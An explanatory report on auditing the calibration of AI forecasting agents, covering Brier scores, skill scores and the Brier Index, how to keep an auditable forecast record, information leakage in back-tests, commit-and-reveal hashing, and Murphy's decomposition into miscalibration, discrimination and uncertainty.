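# Auditing the calibration of AI forecasters: Brier scores broken down by agent, persona, regime and information source

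## What a calibration audit measures

A calibration audit compares a forecaster's probabilities with what happened, to establish whether readers can take those probabilities at face value. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of 200 events a 70% chance, about 140 of them should happen. Meteorologists worked out much of the method for rain forecasts. The forecasters in this report are AI systems that search the news, look up data and return a probability. They are built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

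A hypothetical firm runs several such systems to forecast policy and market events, such as whether a central bank will cut its interest rate in December, whether a tariff bill will pass, or whether a share index will end the quarter higher. One system assigns a probability of 80% to the rate cut. How much money the firm should commit depends on whether events that this system puts at 80% happen about four times in five.

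### The Brier score

A probability forecast is a number between 0 and 1 attached to an event that will either happen or not happen by a stated date. To score it, the auditor codes the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

where p is the stated probability and y the outcome. An 80% forecast of a rate cut scores 0.04 if the cut comes and 0.64 if it does not. Lower is better. A perfect record scores 0, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. Some authors add up the squared errors for both possible outcomes, "yes" and "no", which doubles every figure; *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) does this and reverses the sign as well, so anyone comparing scores from two publications should first check that they use the same version.

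The reason for squaring the error lies in the incentive it creates. Suppose that the true probability of the event is q and the forecaster states p. With probability q the event happens and the score is (1 − p)²; with probability 1 − q it does not, and the score is p². On average, then:

Expected score = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

= (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The stated probability p does not affect the term q(1 − q). The term (p − q)² is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so the expected score is lowest only when the stated probability equals the true one. A score with this property is called a strictly proper scoring rule. Misstating the probability raises the expected score by exactly (p − q)², which *Generating Probabilities From Numerical Weather Forecasts by Logistic Regression* (2009) gives as the Brier score's loss function. For an event with a true probability of 80%, a forecast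 of 80% scores 0.16 on average and a forecast of 95% scores 0.1825.

Scoring forecasts by their plain distance from the outcome does not reward honest probabilities. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds) shows in a footnote that the expected distance is a straight line in the stated probability, so the best report is always 0% or 100%. If the true probability is 80%, a forecaster who honestly says 80% is off by 0.32 on average, while one who says 100% is off by only 0.20. A firm that selected its AI systems on this measure would favour those that exaggerate their confidence.

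### Why calibration alone is not enough

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2022) use the example of a rain forecaster, for whom the frequency of rain on days when the forecast is p should be close to p in the long run, for every p the forecaster uses.

Calibration is an easy standard to meet. If 30% of the firm's questions resolve to "yes" and one of its systems answers 30% to all of them, that system is perfectly calibrated, but the firm has learned nothing about which bill will pass. Foster and Hart give a starker example, in which it rains on every odd day and never on an even one. A forecaster who says 100% on odd days and 0% on even days is calibrated, and so is one who says 50% every day. The first has a Brier score of 0 and the second has a score of 0.25, so the Brier score distinguishes them even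 though both are calibrated.

Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a procedure can guarantee calibrated forecasts in the long run whatever the weather does, so it needs no knowledge of weather. A vendor's claim that its system is "well calibrated" is therefore weak evidence of skill. Foster and Hart conclude that the Brier score is the better test of expertise, though they still consider calibration useful.

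A forecaster can also sort the days perfectly but give them the wrong probabilities. In the same alternating weather, suppose a forecaster says 75% on every wet day and 25% on every dry one. The Brier score is 1/16, or about 0.06, which looks excellent, yet anyone who took the 75% literally would have expected a quarter of those days to be dry, and none were. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) point out in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* that an AI system that separates "yes" from "no" events well can score well while being overconfident, and that decisions that weigh a probability against costs need the probability itself to be right. The Brier score combines miscalibration, discrimination and the uncertainty of the questions, so an audit has to separate them.

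### Skill scores and the Brier Index

A Brier score on its own is hard to read, because easy questions produce low scores for everyone. The usual remedy is a skill score, which measures improvement over a baseline:

Skill score = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score ÷ baseline's Brier score)

A skill score of 0 means the forecasts were no better than the baseline, 1 means they were perfect, and a negative score means the firm would have done better with the baseline. Wang and colleagues tested agents built on eight recent models on 287 questions posed as of 1 July 2026. The best agent removed about 31% of the squared error of a constant 50% forecast, so its skill score was about 0.31 and its Brier score was roughly 0.1725.

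How good a Brier score of 0.1725 is depends on the baseline. As *PredictaBoard* (2025) notes, always forecasting the base rate b gives a Brier score of b(1 − b). If 30% of the events in a set of questions happen, this baseline scores 0.21, and a score of 0.1725 represents a skill of only 0.18. The baseline has an unfair advantage if the auditor computes the base rate from the same questions, since nobody knew that rate when the forecasts were made. Using the rate from earlier questions of the same kind avoids this problem.

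Where a prediction market exists, its price is usually a much harder baseline to beat. For this comparison, *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) subtracts the agent's Brier score from the market's instead of taking a ratio, using the market price at the deadline for submitting the forecast. Zero means that the two are equally accurate. On the 54 questions in Wang and colleagues' set that had a counterpart on Polymarket, the leading agents matched the market when they could search for information, but every model did worse than the market without search.

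The Brier Index is a rescaling of the Brier score for readers who find squared probabilities opaque. Kučinskas and colleagues introduced it at the Forecasting Research Institute, a research organisation that runs ForecastBench, a standing comparison of AI and human forecasters:

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100%

A forecaster with perfect foresight has an index of 100%, one who always says 50% has an index of 50%, and one who is always certain and wrong has an index of 0%. When the index was introduced, superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier geopolitical tournaments) had a Brier score of 0.086 on ForecastBench after an adjustment for question difficulty, which gave them an index of 70.6%. The best AI systems had a score of 0.103 and an index of 67.9%. The index also depends on how confident the forecasts are, so it is not the share of questions answered correctly.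 Someone who says 51% for every event that happens and 49% for every event that does not is on the right side every time but has an index of 51%.

On a single question, the index reduces to the distance between forecast and outcome, which is an improper score, as a footnote by Kučinskas and colleagues shows. They call the index strictly proper because it always rises when the Brier score falls, but a reader pointed out beneath their post that this does not follow. The distortion shrinks over many questions, and both measures rank a given set of results the same way, but the Brier score is safer for training or rewarding a system. Averaging the indices of separate groups also does not give the index of the combined forecasts. For example, two equal groups of forecasts with Brier scores of 0.04 and 0.16 have indices of 80% and 60%, which average 70%, but their combined Brier score of 0.10 gives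 an index of 68.4%. Breakdowns by group should therefore use Brier scores, with the index added at the end for display.

### Agents, personas, regimes and information sources

The firm's 80% forecast came from a particular system, given certain instructions and inputs at a certain time. An audit groups forecasts by these four factors.

An agent is a complete forecasting system, made up of a model version, its instructions, its tools and its procedure for reaching one probability. If the firm moves to a newer model, or starts taking the median of five runs instead of using a single run, it has a new agent with no track record. Metaculus, a forecasting platform that runs tournaments for people and bots, names its own bots after some of these components. For example, "metac-gpt-5-1-high+asknews" uses OpenAI's GPT-5.1 model with a high reasoning setting and the news service AskNews.

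A persona is a role that the instructions give a model while the model and tools stay the same. The firm might put each question to one agent twice, once as a "cautious economist" and once as a "veteran lobbyist". Metaculus's bots also have a persona. Their prompt for yes-or-no questions tells the model that it is a professional forecaster interviewing for a job. The prompt also tells the model to put extra weight on the status quo, which is advice about method rather than part of the role. If the firm changed the role and the advice at once, it could not tell which had moved the probabilities. A new persona technically makes a new agent, since instructions are part of the agent, but the auditor records the persona separately to compare roles with everything else held constant.

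A regime is a condition of the world or of the question under which forecasts may behave differently. The auditor must be able to identify it when the forecast is made. A regime can therefore be "days on which market volatility stood above a set level at the opening", but not "weeks in which the market crashed", because nobody could have sorted the forecasts that way at the time. The length of time until a question settles can also serve as a regime and is easy to record.

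An information source is an input available to the agent when it forecasts, such as news search, a market price or a dataset. Wang and colleagues gave each model the same questions with no tools, with an archive of news and reference pages, with screened web search, and with both the archive and the search.

A cell is one combination of these groups, such as one agent with one persona in volatile markets. Four agents, three personas, two regimes and three sets of sources make 72 cells, so a thousand forecasts spread evenly would leave about 14 in each. The firm still needs the breakdown, because an average can hide a fault in one group. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, measured the confidence of four models at successive points in tasks of up to 50 steps, and found that pooling the points hid overconfidence that appeared only late in a task.

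### AI forecasters and humans in late 2026

On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, with other AIs in second and fifth place, according to the Hindustan Times. The contest had hundreds of entrants. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winning bot, estimates that he spent less than 150 hours on it and a couple of thousand dollars on computing power and data. However, the human entrants were not necessarily the best in the world, and the contest has a horizon of four months. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compared recent tournament results like this one to exhibition matches.

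ForecastBench uses superforecasters as its human standard. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. For the leading system, from Cassi AI, the test of equal accuracy gave a one-sided p-value of 0.41, far too high to reject equality. But the superforecasters last made predictions in 2024, so their performance on later questions, which they never saw, is a statistical extrapolation.

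Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* criticized the finding partly on this ground. Good Judgment has a stake in the answer because it supplies superforecasters' work to clients, but the Institute also concedes that the extrapolation grows less reliable with time. Good Judgment adds that the 2024 superforecasters worked largely alone and updated their forecasts little, whereas in practice they work in teams and revise. It also notes that forecasts by an older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices shown to it. An agent that repeats a market price has the same calibration as the market and gives the firm no information beyond that price.

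FutureEval, Metaculus's tournament series for bots, has more recent human forecasts. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question, with a two-sided p-value of 0.935. If the two teams were equally accurate, a gap at least this large would occur about 94% of the time, so the result is no evidence that the professionals are better. It does not prove that the teams are equal either. In spring the bots trailed by 1.25 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.87 points behind to 2.37 ahead. The longer trend is clearer, since the bots trailed by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot in the summer tournament, which is compatible with the Cup result because anyone can enter the Cup.

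The best AI systems seem to perform about as well as strong human forecasters on short-term questions with clear answers. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) goes a little further and says that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on such questions, but leaves open how well this carries over to other kinds.

### Why a tournament rank does not vouch for one forecast

The firm still can't tell from this what to do with its 80%. The tournament result may come from a combination of systems that the firm does not own. On yes-or-no questions, FutureEval's bot team uses the median of ten systems' forecasts. In spring, the team trailed the professionals by 1.25 points, while the top bot alone trailed them by 4.51. Ranks also depend on the contest's rules. Metaculus ranks bots by the sum of their scores relative to other entrants, which rewards answering many questions. The bot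 "futuresearch" had a top-five average score in spring, but it forecast on only 51 questions and finished 41st.

Ranking agents by Brier score alone can mislead. Suppose agent A forecasts either 95% or 5%, and the events happen 85% and 15% of the time respectively. Agent B forecasts either 70% or 30%, and the events happen at exactly those rates. A's Brier score of 0.1375 is better than B's 0.21, but A is overconfident, and a firm that bet on its 95% forecasts would lose three times as often as it expected. A is still the better forecaster to use, provided someone corrects its probabilities.

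The outcome of a single forecast also cannot show which probability was right. Good Judgment reports that before the Federal Reserve's September 2025 meeting, superforecasters held at 100% for a rate cut, while the market was in the low 90s and an AI system fluctuated below 90%. The Fed cut rates, and Good Judgment counts this in the superforecasters' favour. But a cut would also have been the likely outcome if its true probability had been 90%.

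Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, so how much to trust a single 80% forecast depends on the record of similar forecasts. The audit's groups define which forecasts count as similar. Suppose the agent that made the December forecast gave 80% on 200 earlier questions, and 160 of the events happened. Half of the questions were about central banks, and 92 of those 100 events happened. The other half were about legislation, and 68 of those 100 happened. The agent's 80% is right on average, but too low for a central bank question like the rate cut and too high for a legislative one like the tariff bill.

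## Building a forecast record that can be audited

The 200 earlier forecasts in that example were useful because the firm had kept them and had noted which ones concerned central banks. It could not have rebuilt them later, because the provider might have withdrawn the model and nobody would have remembered the exact instructions it was given in March. The firm therefore has to write each row of its record in stages, as the forecasting happens.

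### The fields of one row

Each row of the record holds one forecast by one agent on one question. Before the agent runs, the firm gives the question a serial number and writes down its exact wording and settlement rule, which names the deadline and the source that decides the outcome. If the question is "Will the central bank ease policy in December?", people could dispute the answer if the bank leaves its rate alone but starts buying bonds. Anyone can settle "Will the policy rate be lower after the meeting of 10 December than before it?" from the bank's statement.

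For questions that compare a later value with an earlier one, the record also needs the earlier value and its date. ForecastBench, for example, includes questions about whether a share price will be higher on a later day than on the day of the forecast. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, points out that the value supplied with such a question can date from when the question was written, and the price may have changed a good deal since. An agent that relies on the old value is using a different baseline from the one used to score its forecast.

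The next fields record the agent's full model version, its procedure for reaching a single probability, and the exact text of its persona. A label such as "cautious economist" is not enough, because several drafts of the instructions may share it, and any change in wording could change the probabilities.

The record needs two fields for information sources, one for what the firm offered and one for what the agent opened. Murphy's agent can fetch the price history and search the web when it forecasts share prices, but for temperatures at French weather stations it gets a statistical estimate and no search. A general note that "this agent searches the web" would therefore be wrong for the temperature forecasts. An agent may also have a search tool and never use it, and only the log of the run will show this.

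When the forecast arrives, the firm records the time to the minute, the probability from each run, the final probability and the market price at that moment. A price from the next morning may reflect news that the agent could not have seen. When the question settles, the firm fills in the remaining fields with the outcome, the date, a saved copy of the deciding document and the name of whoever read it.

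### Why the labels come first

The regime label should also be recorded in the row before the outcome is known. Suppose the agent gave an 80% probability to each of 50 events in calm markets and 50 in volatile ones, and 40 in each group happened. An analyst who labels the regimes afterwards will find days that could go either way. Without meaning to bias the result, she might move five misses from calm to volatile because the market looks nervous in hindsight, and five hits from volatile to calm. The calm group would then have 45 hits out of 50 and the volatile group 35, so the agent would appear underconfident in calm markets and overconfident in volatile ones, although it was calibrated in both.

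The firm can prevent it by writing down a rule, such as a volatility index above 20 at the previous close, and having a program apply the rule when the forecast arrives. Topic labels such as "central bank" and "legislation" can be assigned the same way. The firm can add a better definition later as a new column, computed the same way for every row, but any pattern found in that column needs to be checked on forecasts made after the definition was written.

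### How a record misleads

The crudest way to distort a forecast record is to remove questions after seeing how they turned out. Suppose 80 of 100 events forecast at 80% happen, and the firm discards ten of the misses as unfair. Then 80 of the remaining 90 events happened, or 89%, and a calibrated agent looks underconfident. If questions have serial numbers, an auditor can detect the deletions, because every number must lead to a row that is settled, pending or void.

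Questions can also be temporarily missing from the record because they haven't settled yet. A question about whether a bill will pass by the end of the year settles as "yes" as soon as the bill passes, but it can settle as "no" only on 31 December. Suppose 30 of 100 such questions settle as "yes", spread evenly over the year. By the end of June, about 15 questions will have settled, all as "yes". An auditor should therefore count a question only once its deadline has passed, even if it settled months earlier.

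A question is void when nobody can settle it under the rule as written. *We Grade Our Own Forecasts* (Habib, 2026) published a scorecard for World Monitor, a service Habib founded that issues AI forecasts on geopolitics and economics. In July 2026 the scorecard listed 124 resolved entries, of which 92 were void because their settlement rules were too vague. Habib has since withdrawn the July figures as unreliable, but if the void rate were anywhere near that level, readers could not tell whether the scored forecasts were typical. The record should keep void questions and the reason each was voided, and the person who declares a question void should not be able to see the forecasts.

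Habib withdrew the figures because an audit had found that the scorer counted some forecasts more than once and scored some on a later probability than the one first published. The same page had carried a promise that judged forecasts would keep their original probabilities forever, so an auditor should recompute scores from the raw rows and not rely on a description of the method. Overwriting an early probability with a later one usually improves the forecaster's score. If the event happens, an agent that says 60% two months ahead and 95% on the eve of the decision scores 0.16 on the first forecast and 0.0025 on the second. HeroX, which hosts prize competitions, told entrants in a forecasting contest that its scoring program had made a related error by leaving out the first day's forecast. The correction generally changed overall Brier scores by 0.01 or less. Giving every update its own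 row and never editing an old one prevents overwriting. How much each update should count in the score is a separate choice.

The World Monitor audit also found outcomes that the scorer had recorded without reading the data that decide them. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, cite an error rate of 1–5% for one set of questions that an AI search service had settled. Even small error rates distort the ends of the scale. If an event has a true probability q and a share e of outcomes are wrong at random, the record will show it happening with frequency

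q(1 − e) + (1 − q)e

If events have a 98% chance of happening and 3% of questions are settled wrongly, the record will show the events happening about 95% of the time. An agent that correctly says 98% would then look overconfident. The firm can estimate the error rate by having a second person settle a sample of questions again.

Runs that crash or time out cause a different problem because some systems record them as 50% forecasts. In an early experiment, Murphy found that one version of his agent, built on the model Kimi K2.5, submitted forecasts on 6.2% of market questions, while a version with the running summary did so on 82.4%. The first version's failures were recorded as 50%, but the second could fall back on an intermediate estimate. The second version seemed far more accurate, but Murphy left the comparison out of his results because it mixed forecasting quality with the ability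 to recover from crashes. For example, if an agent's completed forecasts score 0.10 and 94% of its entries are 50% placeholders, its recorded Brier score is about 0.24.

Failed runs entered as 50% are harder to spot when an agent averages several runs. Four runs at 95% and one failed run entered as 50% average 86%, which looks like an ordinary cautious forecast. In the individual runs, a cluster of forecasts at exactly 50% is a warning sign. The firm should leave failed runs blank, record the reason, and decide in advance how many completed runs a forecast requires. It also has to report how many questions each agent completed, since leaving failed runs blank improves the score of an agent that crashes mostly on hard questions.

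A model can change while its name stays the same. According to Paleka and colleagues, most providers keep the weights of a dated version fixed after release. However, the hidden instructions around a model can change, and a general name such as "latest" may be switched to a new version. An auditor can check for changes by giving the agent the same small batch of questions, with the same background text, every week. A sudden shift in its answers suggests that something has changed.

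Finally, two agents may have answered different questions. In Murphy's comparison on ForecastBench, xAI's Grok 4.20 forecast in one of two rounds and a system called Foresight-32B in the other. Grok had a Brier Index of 70.5% and Foresight 69.3%, a lead of 1.2 points. But Foresight's round was easier, since a simple baseline of market prices and past frequencies scored 70.8% in that round and 69.0% in Grok's. Relative to the baseline, Grok led by 2.9 points, although neither system differed significantly from it. Murphy estimates that question difficulty accounts for 62% of the variation in performance. Statistical adjustment can remove some of this effect, but giving every agent every question is safer.

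### Live forecasts and back-tests

A live record takes time to accumulate, because a forecast about December can't be scored until December. The alternative is a back-test, in which the firm picks a past date, gives the agent only information from before that date, and asks about events whose outcomes are already known. Murphy could run his agent five times on each of 400 questions in one to three hours, for about $250. Paleka and colleagues regard live forecasting as the gold standard, because later information can leak into a back-test in ways that are hard to block.

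An agent can sometimes deduce the answer to a back-test question from the fact that the question has already settled. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. An agent that knows it is being tested in 2025 can infer that she did not, because she would have turned 100 in 2026 and a "yes" could not have settled yet. Paleka and colleagues found the reverse case in a set of questions that had settled by January 2024. One asked whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036, and only "yes" could have settled so early. At least 3.8% of the questions in that set had this flaw, as did at least 10% of those in another set, PROPHET. The deadline rule also fixes this problem, because it limits a back-test to questions for which every possible answer could have settled by the test date.

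Questions written afterwards from news reports have a related fault, since newspapers mostly report things that happened. One dataset asks whether someone will find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. To measure how well the answers could be guessed from the questions alone, Paleka and colleagues trained DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, on earlier questions from the dataset without giving it any news. On later questions with four possible answers, it was right up to 80% of the time, against 25% for random guessing. When they rebuilt the dataset with a newer model and better instructions, the figure was still 55%. A firm that generates its own questions could run the same test.

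Search engines can also leak later information, even with a date limit. Paleka and colleagues searched for the winner of the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, restricted to January to September of that year, and got a page dated 14 January that mentioned the prize, which the committee announced in October. The page had presumably changed after its stated date. A filter that checks the text can catch this. Leakage through a search engine's ranking is much harder to filter out, because later events can affect which old pages it selects, and that selection can be a hint even if the pages contain no later information. A search for "wuhan" limited to before December 2018 gave prominence to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. A search for "October 7" limited to before 2022 brought up conflict in the Middle East, whereas "June 18" under the same limit brought up nothing about the Battle of Waterloo.

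Official figures can leak later information in the same way when they are revised. Enron restated its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002, and many databases no longer hold the original numbers. A back-test that downloads old economic data today may get revised values that no forecaster had at the time.

The remaining route is the model's training data. Companies publish a cutoff date for a model's knowledge as guidance for users, but do not guarantee it. Paleka and colleagues asked a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 when Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping that year, and it replied that it knew of no meeting. When they told the model that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They acknowledge that this may have been a guess, since press reports in October had discussed a possible meeting. They suggest leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff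 or, more strictly, using only events from after the model's release. The stricter rule leaves few events to test on when companies release new models every few months.

### How much leakage remains

Murphy tried to close these routes and then measured how much later information still got through. His agent used a search engine with a date limit, and a second model, Gemini 3 Flash, read each result and discarded any that seemed to contain information from after the forecast date. The data tools returned data only up to that date, and the agent could not open pages likely to show the outcome. A third model, Grok 4.1 Fast, then checked 2,272 search results from one round of questions. It judged that 341 contained later information and that the filter had caught 320 of them. The other 21 made up 1.5% of the results that reached the agent.

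These 21 results came from 14 questions, 18% of the 76 where the agent searched the web and 7% of all 200 in the round. If the leaks had revealed all 14 answers, lowering the Brier scores on those questions from, say, 0.20 to 0, the average over the round would have fallen by 0.014. That is close to the gap of 0.017 between superforecasters and the best AI systems on ForecastBench when the Brier Index came out. The real effect was probably much smaller, because a page can contain later information without containing the answer, but Murphy did not measure it. Rescoring the round without those 14 questions would give a first indication of its size.

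The count of leaks is uncertain because no person checked Grok's verdicts. Grok flagged a page on the conflict in Ethiopia because it linked to an update dated three days after the cutoff, although the page's own text contained nothing from after the cutoff. The filter also removed 577 results that Grok classified as harmless, about 30% of all the results it classified that way, so the agent had less to read than it would have had in live use. A back-test can therefore understate an agent's ability as well as overstate it.

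The audit also could not establish what the models had learned in training. Murphy chose models whose stated cutoffs fell before the questions, by about nine months for Gemini 3.1 Pro and about two for GPT-5.4, but he describes this as a selection criterion, not proof. *From Forecast Scores to Auditable Benchmarks* presents its scores on 24 past events only as a stress test, because hiding later information only partly controls leakage. Back-tests give the firm an easy way to discard weak agents. Each row should show whether the forecast was live, and the firm should stake money only on calibration figures from live rows.

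### Commit and reveal

An outsider still has to trust that the firm recorded its 80% in October and not after the bank's announcement. The firm may not want to publish the forecast in October, since competitors could use it. Commit-and-reveal solves both problems with a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of characters. The same text always produces the same string, changing a single digit produces a completely different one, and nobody can feasibly work back from the string to the text. The firm publishes the string before the outcome and the text afterwards, so anyone can check that they match.

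*Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) describes a contest in which AI agents all forecast the same set of about seven Polymarket questions each round. Each agent combines the round number, its probabilities and a long random number called a salt, and posts a hash of the combination on a public blockchain before a deadline. At the deadline, the contest stores the market prices for comparison. The agents then reveal their probabilities and salts, and a program on the blockchain recomputes each hash and checks it against the one posted earlier. Without the salt, a rival could hash likely forecasts until one matched, because the contest allows only 10,001 different probabilities per question. The reported results come from a simulation, so they do not yet show how the contest works with real agents.

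A matching hash proves that the forecast existed by a certain time and has not changed since, but it doesn't prove that the firm revealed every forecast. If the firm commits forecasts from twenty agents and later reveals only the best, an auditor can count the unopened hashes, but someone who enters a public contest under twenty names would be harder to catch. The firm should hash the whole row as it stands before settlement, including the persona text and the regime label, because a hash of the probability alone leaves the labels open to change. It can email the hash to an outside auditor, who keeps the dated message, so it doesn't need a blockchain.

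### A sample row

The row below shows how the December rate cut might be recorded after settlement. All entries are invented. The hash covers everything above it in the table.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Serial number and type | 0417, live |
| Question | Will the policy rate be lower after the central bank's meeting of 10 December 2026 than before it? |
| Settlement rule | The bank's published statement decides; void if the bank postpones the meeting beyond 31 December |
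| Time of forecast | 12 October 2026, 14:05 UTC |
| Model version | forecast-model-4.2, build of 14 August 2026 |
| Procedure | Median of the completed runs out of five; at least three must finish |
| Persona text | "You are a cautious economist." |
| Sources offered | News search, inflation dataset; no market price |
| Sources opened | Six news articles (copies saved), inflation dataset |
| Regime label | Long horizon (59 days; limit 30) and calm market (volatility index 16 at the previous close; limit 20) |
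| Individual runs | 0.76, 0.80, 0.80, 0.83; the fifth timed out |
| Final probability | 0.80 |
| Market price | 0.74 at 14:05 UTC |
| Hash | Sent to the outside auditor at 14:06 UTC |
| Outcome | 1 (the bank cut its rate) |
| Settlement | 10 December 2026, from a saved copy of the statement, by an employee who had not seen the forecast |
| Brier score | Agent 0.04, market 0.07 |

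## Splitting the Brier score into miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty

Once the firm has enough settled rows, it can average their Brier scores, but the average mixes faults in the agent with the difficulty of the questions. Suppose an agent has 100 settled forecasts and used only two probabilities. It gave 40 events a 90% chance, and 28 of them happened. It gave the other 60 a 10% chance, and 12 happened. The agent was off by 0.1 on 76 questions and by 0.9 on 24, so its Brier score is 0.202. Forecasting the base rate of 40% every time would have scored 0.24.

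The agent beat the base rate, but not by much. It may be poor at telling likely events from unlikely ones, or it may do that well and attach the wrong numbers. The firm can correct wrong numbers with a formula, whereas poor sorting calls for a better agent or better information. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy (not the Murphy who tested his own agent on ForecastBench) published an identity that separates the two faults:

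Brier score = UNC + REL − RES

The uncertainty term UNC depends only on the questions. The miscalibration term REL is how much the agent's Brier score worsens because its probabilities don't match how often events happen, and the discrimination term RES is how much the score improves because the agent separates more likely events from less likely ones. This agent's Brier score is UNC + REL − RES = 0.240 + 0.022 − 0.060 = 0.202.

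### Deriving the identity

Allan Murphy's proof was long and partly geometrical. In *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, Siegert gets the same result by scoring three sets of forecasts against the same outcomes. The first set contains the forecasts the agent issued. The second, the recalibrated set, replaces each stated probability with the observed frequency, so 90% becomes 70% and 10% becomes 20%. The third gives every question the base rate.

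| Forecasts | On the 40 questions | On the 60 questions | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issued | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.202 |
| Recalibrated | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.180 |
| Base rate | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.240 |

The three terms are then differences between scores:

REL = issued − recalibrated = 0.202 − 0.180 = 0.022

RES = base rate − recalibrated = 0.240 − 0.180 = 0.060

UNC = base rate = 0.240

Adding UNC and REL and subtracting RES must return the Brier score of the issued forecasts, because everything else cancels. That would be true of any three sets of forecasts. The differences mean something because of how the Brier score behaves within a group of questions that share one forecast. If the forecast is p and a share f of the events happened, the group's average score is

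(p − f)² + f(1 − f)

which is the formula for the expected score with the observed frequency f in place of the true probability. Recalibrating sets p equal to f and removes the squared part. The gap between the issued and recalibrated scores is therefore (p − f)². Forecasting the base rate b leaves a squared part of (b − f)², which is the gap between the base-rate and recalibrated scores. Averaging over all forecasts gives the formulas that most textbooks print:

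REL = average of (p − f)² = 0.4 × (0.9 − 0.7)² + 0.6 × (0.1 − 0.2)² = 0.022

RES = average of (f − b)² = 0.4 × (0.7 − 0.4)² + 0.6 × (0.2 − 0.4)² = 0.060

UNC = b(1 − b) = 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.240

*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) proves that RES is also the variance of the recalibrated forecasts. If events occur at the same frequency whatever an agent forecasts, this variance is zero and the agent has no discrimination. Bröcker's *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) shows that every strictly proper scoring rule splits in the same way. The Brier score is special only in that its terms are squared distances.

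The split also explains why the overconfident agent A, which forecast 95% and 5%, had a better Brier score than the calibrated agent B, which forecast 70% and 30%. If each uses its two probabilities equally often, UNC is 0.25 for both. A's forecasts were 10 points too extreme, which gives it a REL of 0.01, but its RES is 0.1225. B has a REL of 0 and a RES of only 0.04. A's miscalibration raises its Brier score by much less than its sorting lowers it.

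### Comparing forecasters with the three terms

UNC is the same for everyone who answers the same questions, so it drops out of a comparison. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov use this to divide an agent's lead over the market into a part due to discrimination and a part due to calibration:

Lead = (agent's RES − market's RES) + (market's REL − agent's REL)

Suppose the market scored 0.190 on the firm's 100 questions, with a RES of 0.052 and a REL of 0.002. The agent's score is 0.012 worse. It was 0.008 better than the market on discrimination, and scored worse overall only because it was 0.020 worse on calibration. A firm that looked only at the total score might have discarded the agent.

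When forecasters answer different questions, differences in UNC can reverse their ranking by Brier score. *External Correspondence* (Yates, 1982) describes two hypothetical diagnosticians who estimate the chance that patients have a disease. A has a Brier score of 0.13 and B has 0.23, so A looks far better. But only 10% of A's patients had the disease, compared with 45% of B's, so UNC is 0.09 for A and 0.2475 for B. A therefore scored 0.04 worse than always forecasting the base rate for their own patients would have, while B scored 0.0175 better.

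The base rate can be too easy a standard. If central banks cut rates at most meetings one year and at hardly any the next, an agent that noticed only the change of year would get a respectable RES. Siegert recommends comparing forecasts with what the user would otherwise rely on, such as a simple rule that follows a trend. He illustrates this with forecasts of European summer temperatures, using a related score for quantities instead of events. When he replaced the long-run average with a forecast based on the previous year's temperature, the discrimination term fell from 0.079 to 0.043 degrees. The miscalibration term did not change, because it does not involve the reference forecast.

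### Reliability diagrams

A reliability diagram shows the same terms as distances. The horizontal axis gives the stated probability and the vertical axis gives how often the events happened. The firm's agent has two points, one at (0.9, 0.7) and one at (0.1, 0.2). Perfectly calibrated forecasts lie on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. REL is the average squared vertical distance from the points to that diagonal, weighted by the number of forecasts at each point. RES is the same weighted average, but with distances measured to a horizontal line at the base rate, here 0.4.

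The shape of the curve shows how an agent is miscalibrated. The curve for the firm's agent lies above the diagonal on the left and below it on the right. This means the agent is overconfident, because events it rates unlikely happen more often than it predicts, and events it rates likely happen less often. A curve steeper than the diagonal means underconfidence. If the whole curve lies below the diagonal, the agent's probabilities are too high throughout. The diagram needs a small bar chart underneath showing the number of forecasts at each probability, since a point far from the diagonal matters little if it is based on only three forecasts.

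Perfect discrimination requires every point in such a diagram to sit at a height of either 0 or 1, but unlike calibration, it does not depend on the points' horizontal positions. Yates gives the deliberately absurd example of a stock analyst who uses only even tenths (0%, 20%, 40% and so on) for days when the Dow Jones average rises and only odd tenths for all other days. Taken at face value, the forecasts are useless, but anyone who knew the code could use them to predict the market perfectly.

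### What binning does to the terms

The identity is exact only if all forecasts within each group are equal. An agent that averages several runs can produce almost any value, so few of its forecasts will match. Auditors usually handle this by binning the forecasts, for example by putting all those between 80% and 100% into one group and using their average as the group's forecast.

Suppose the 40 forecasts at 90% were really 20 at 95%, of which 16 came true, and 20 at 85%, of which 12 came true. The bin still has an average forecast of 90% and a frequency of 70%, so the three terms still add up to 0.202. The actual Brier score is lower, at 0.199, because events with higher forecasts within the bin happened more often, which the binned terms don't measure.

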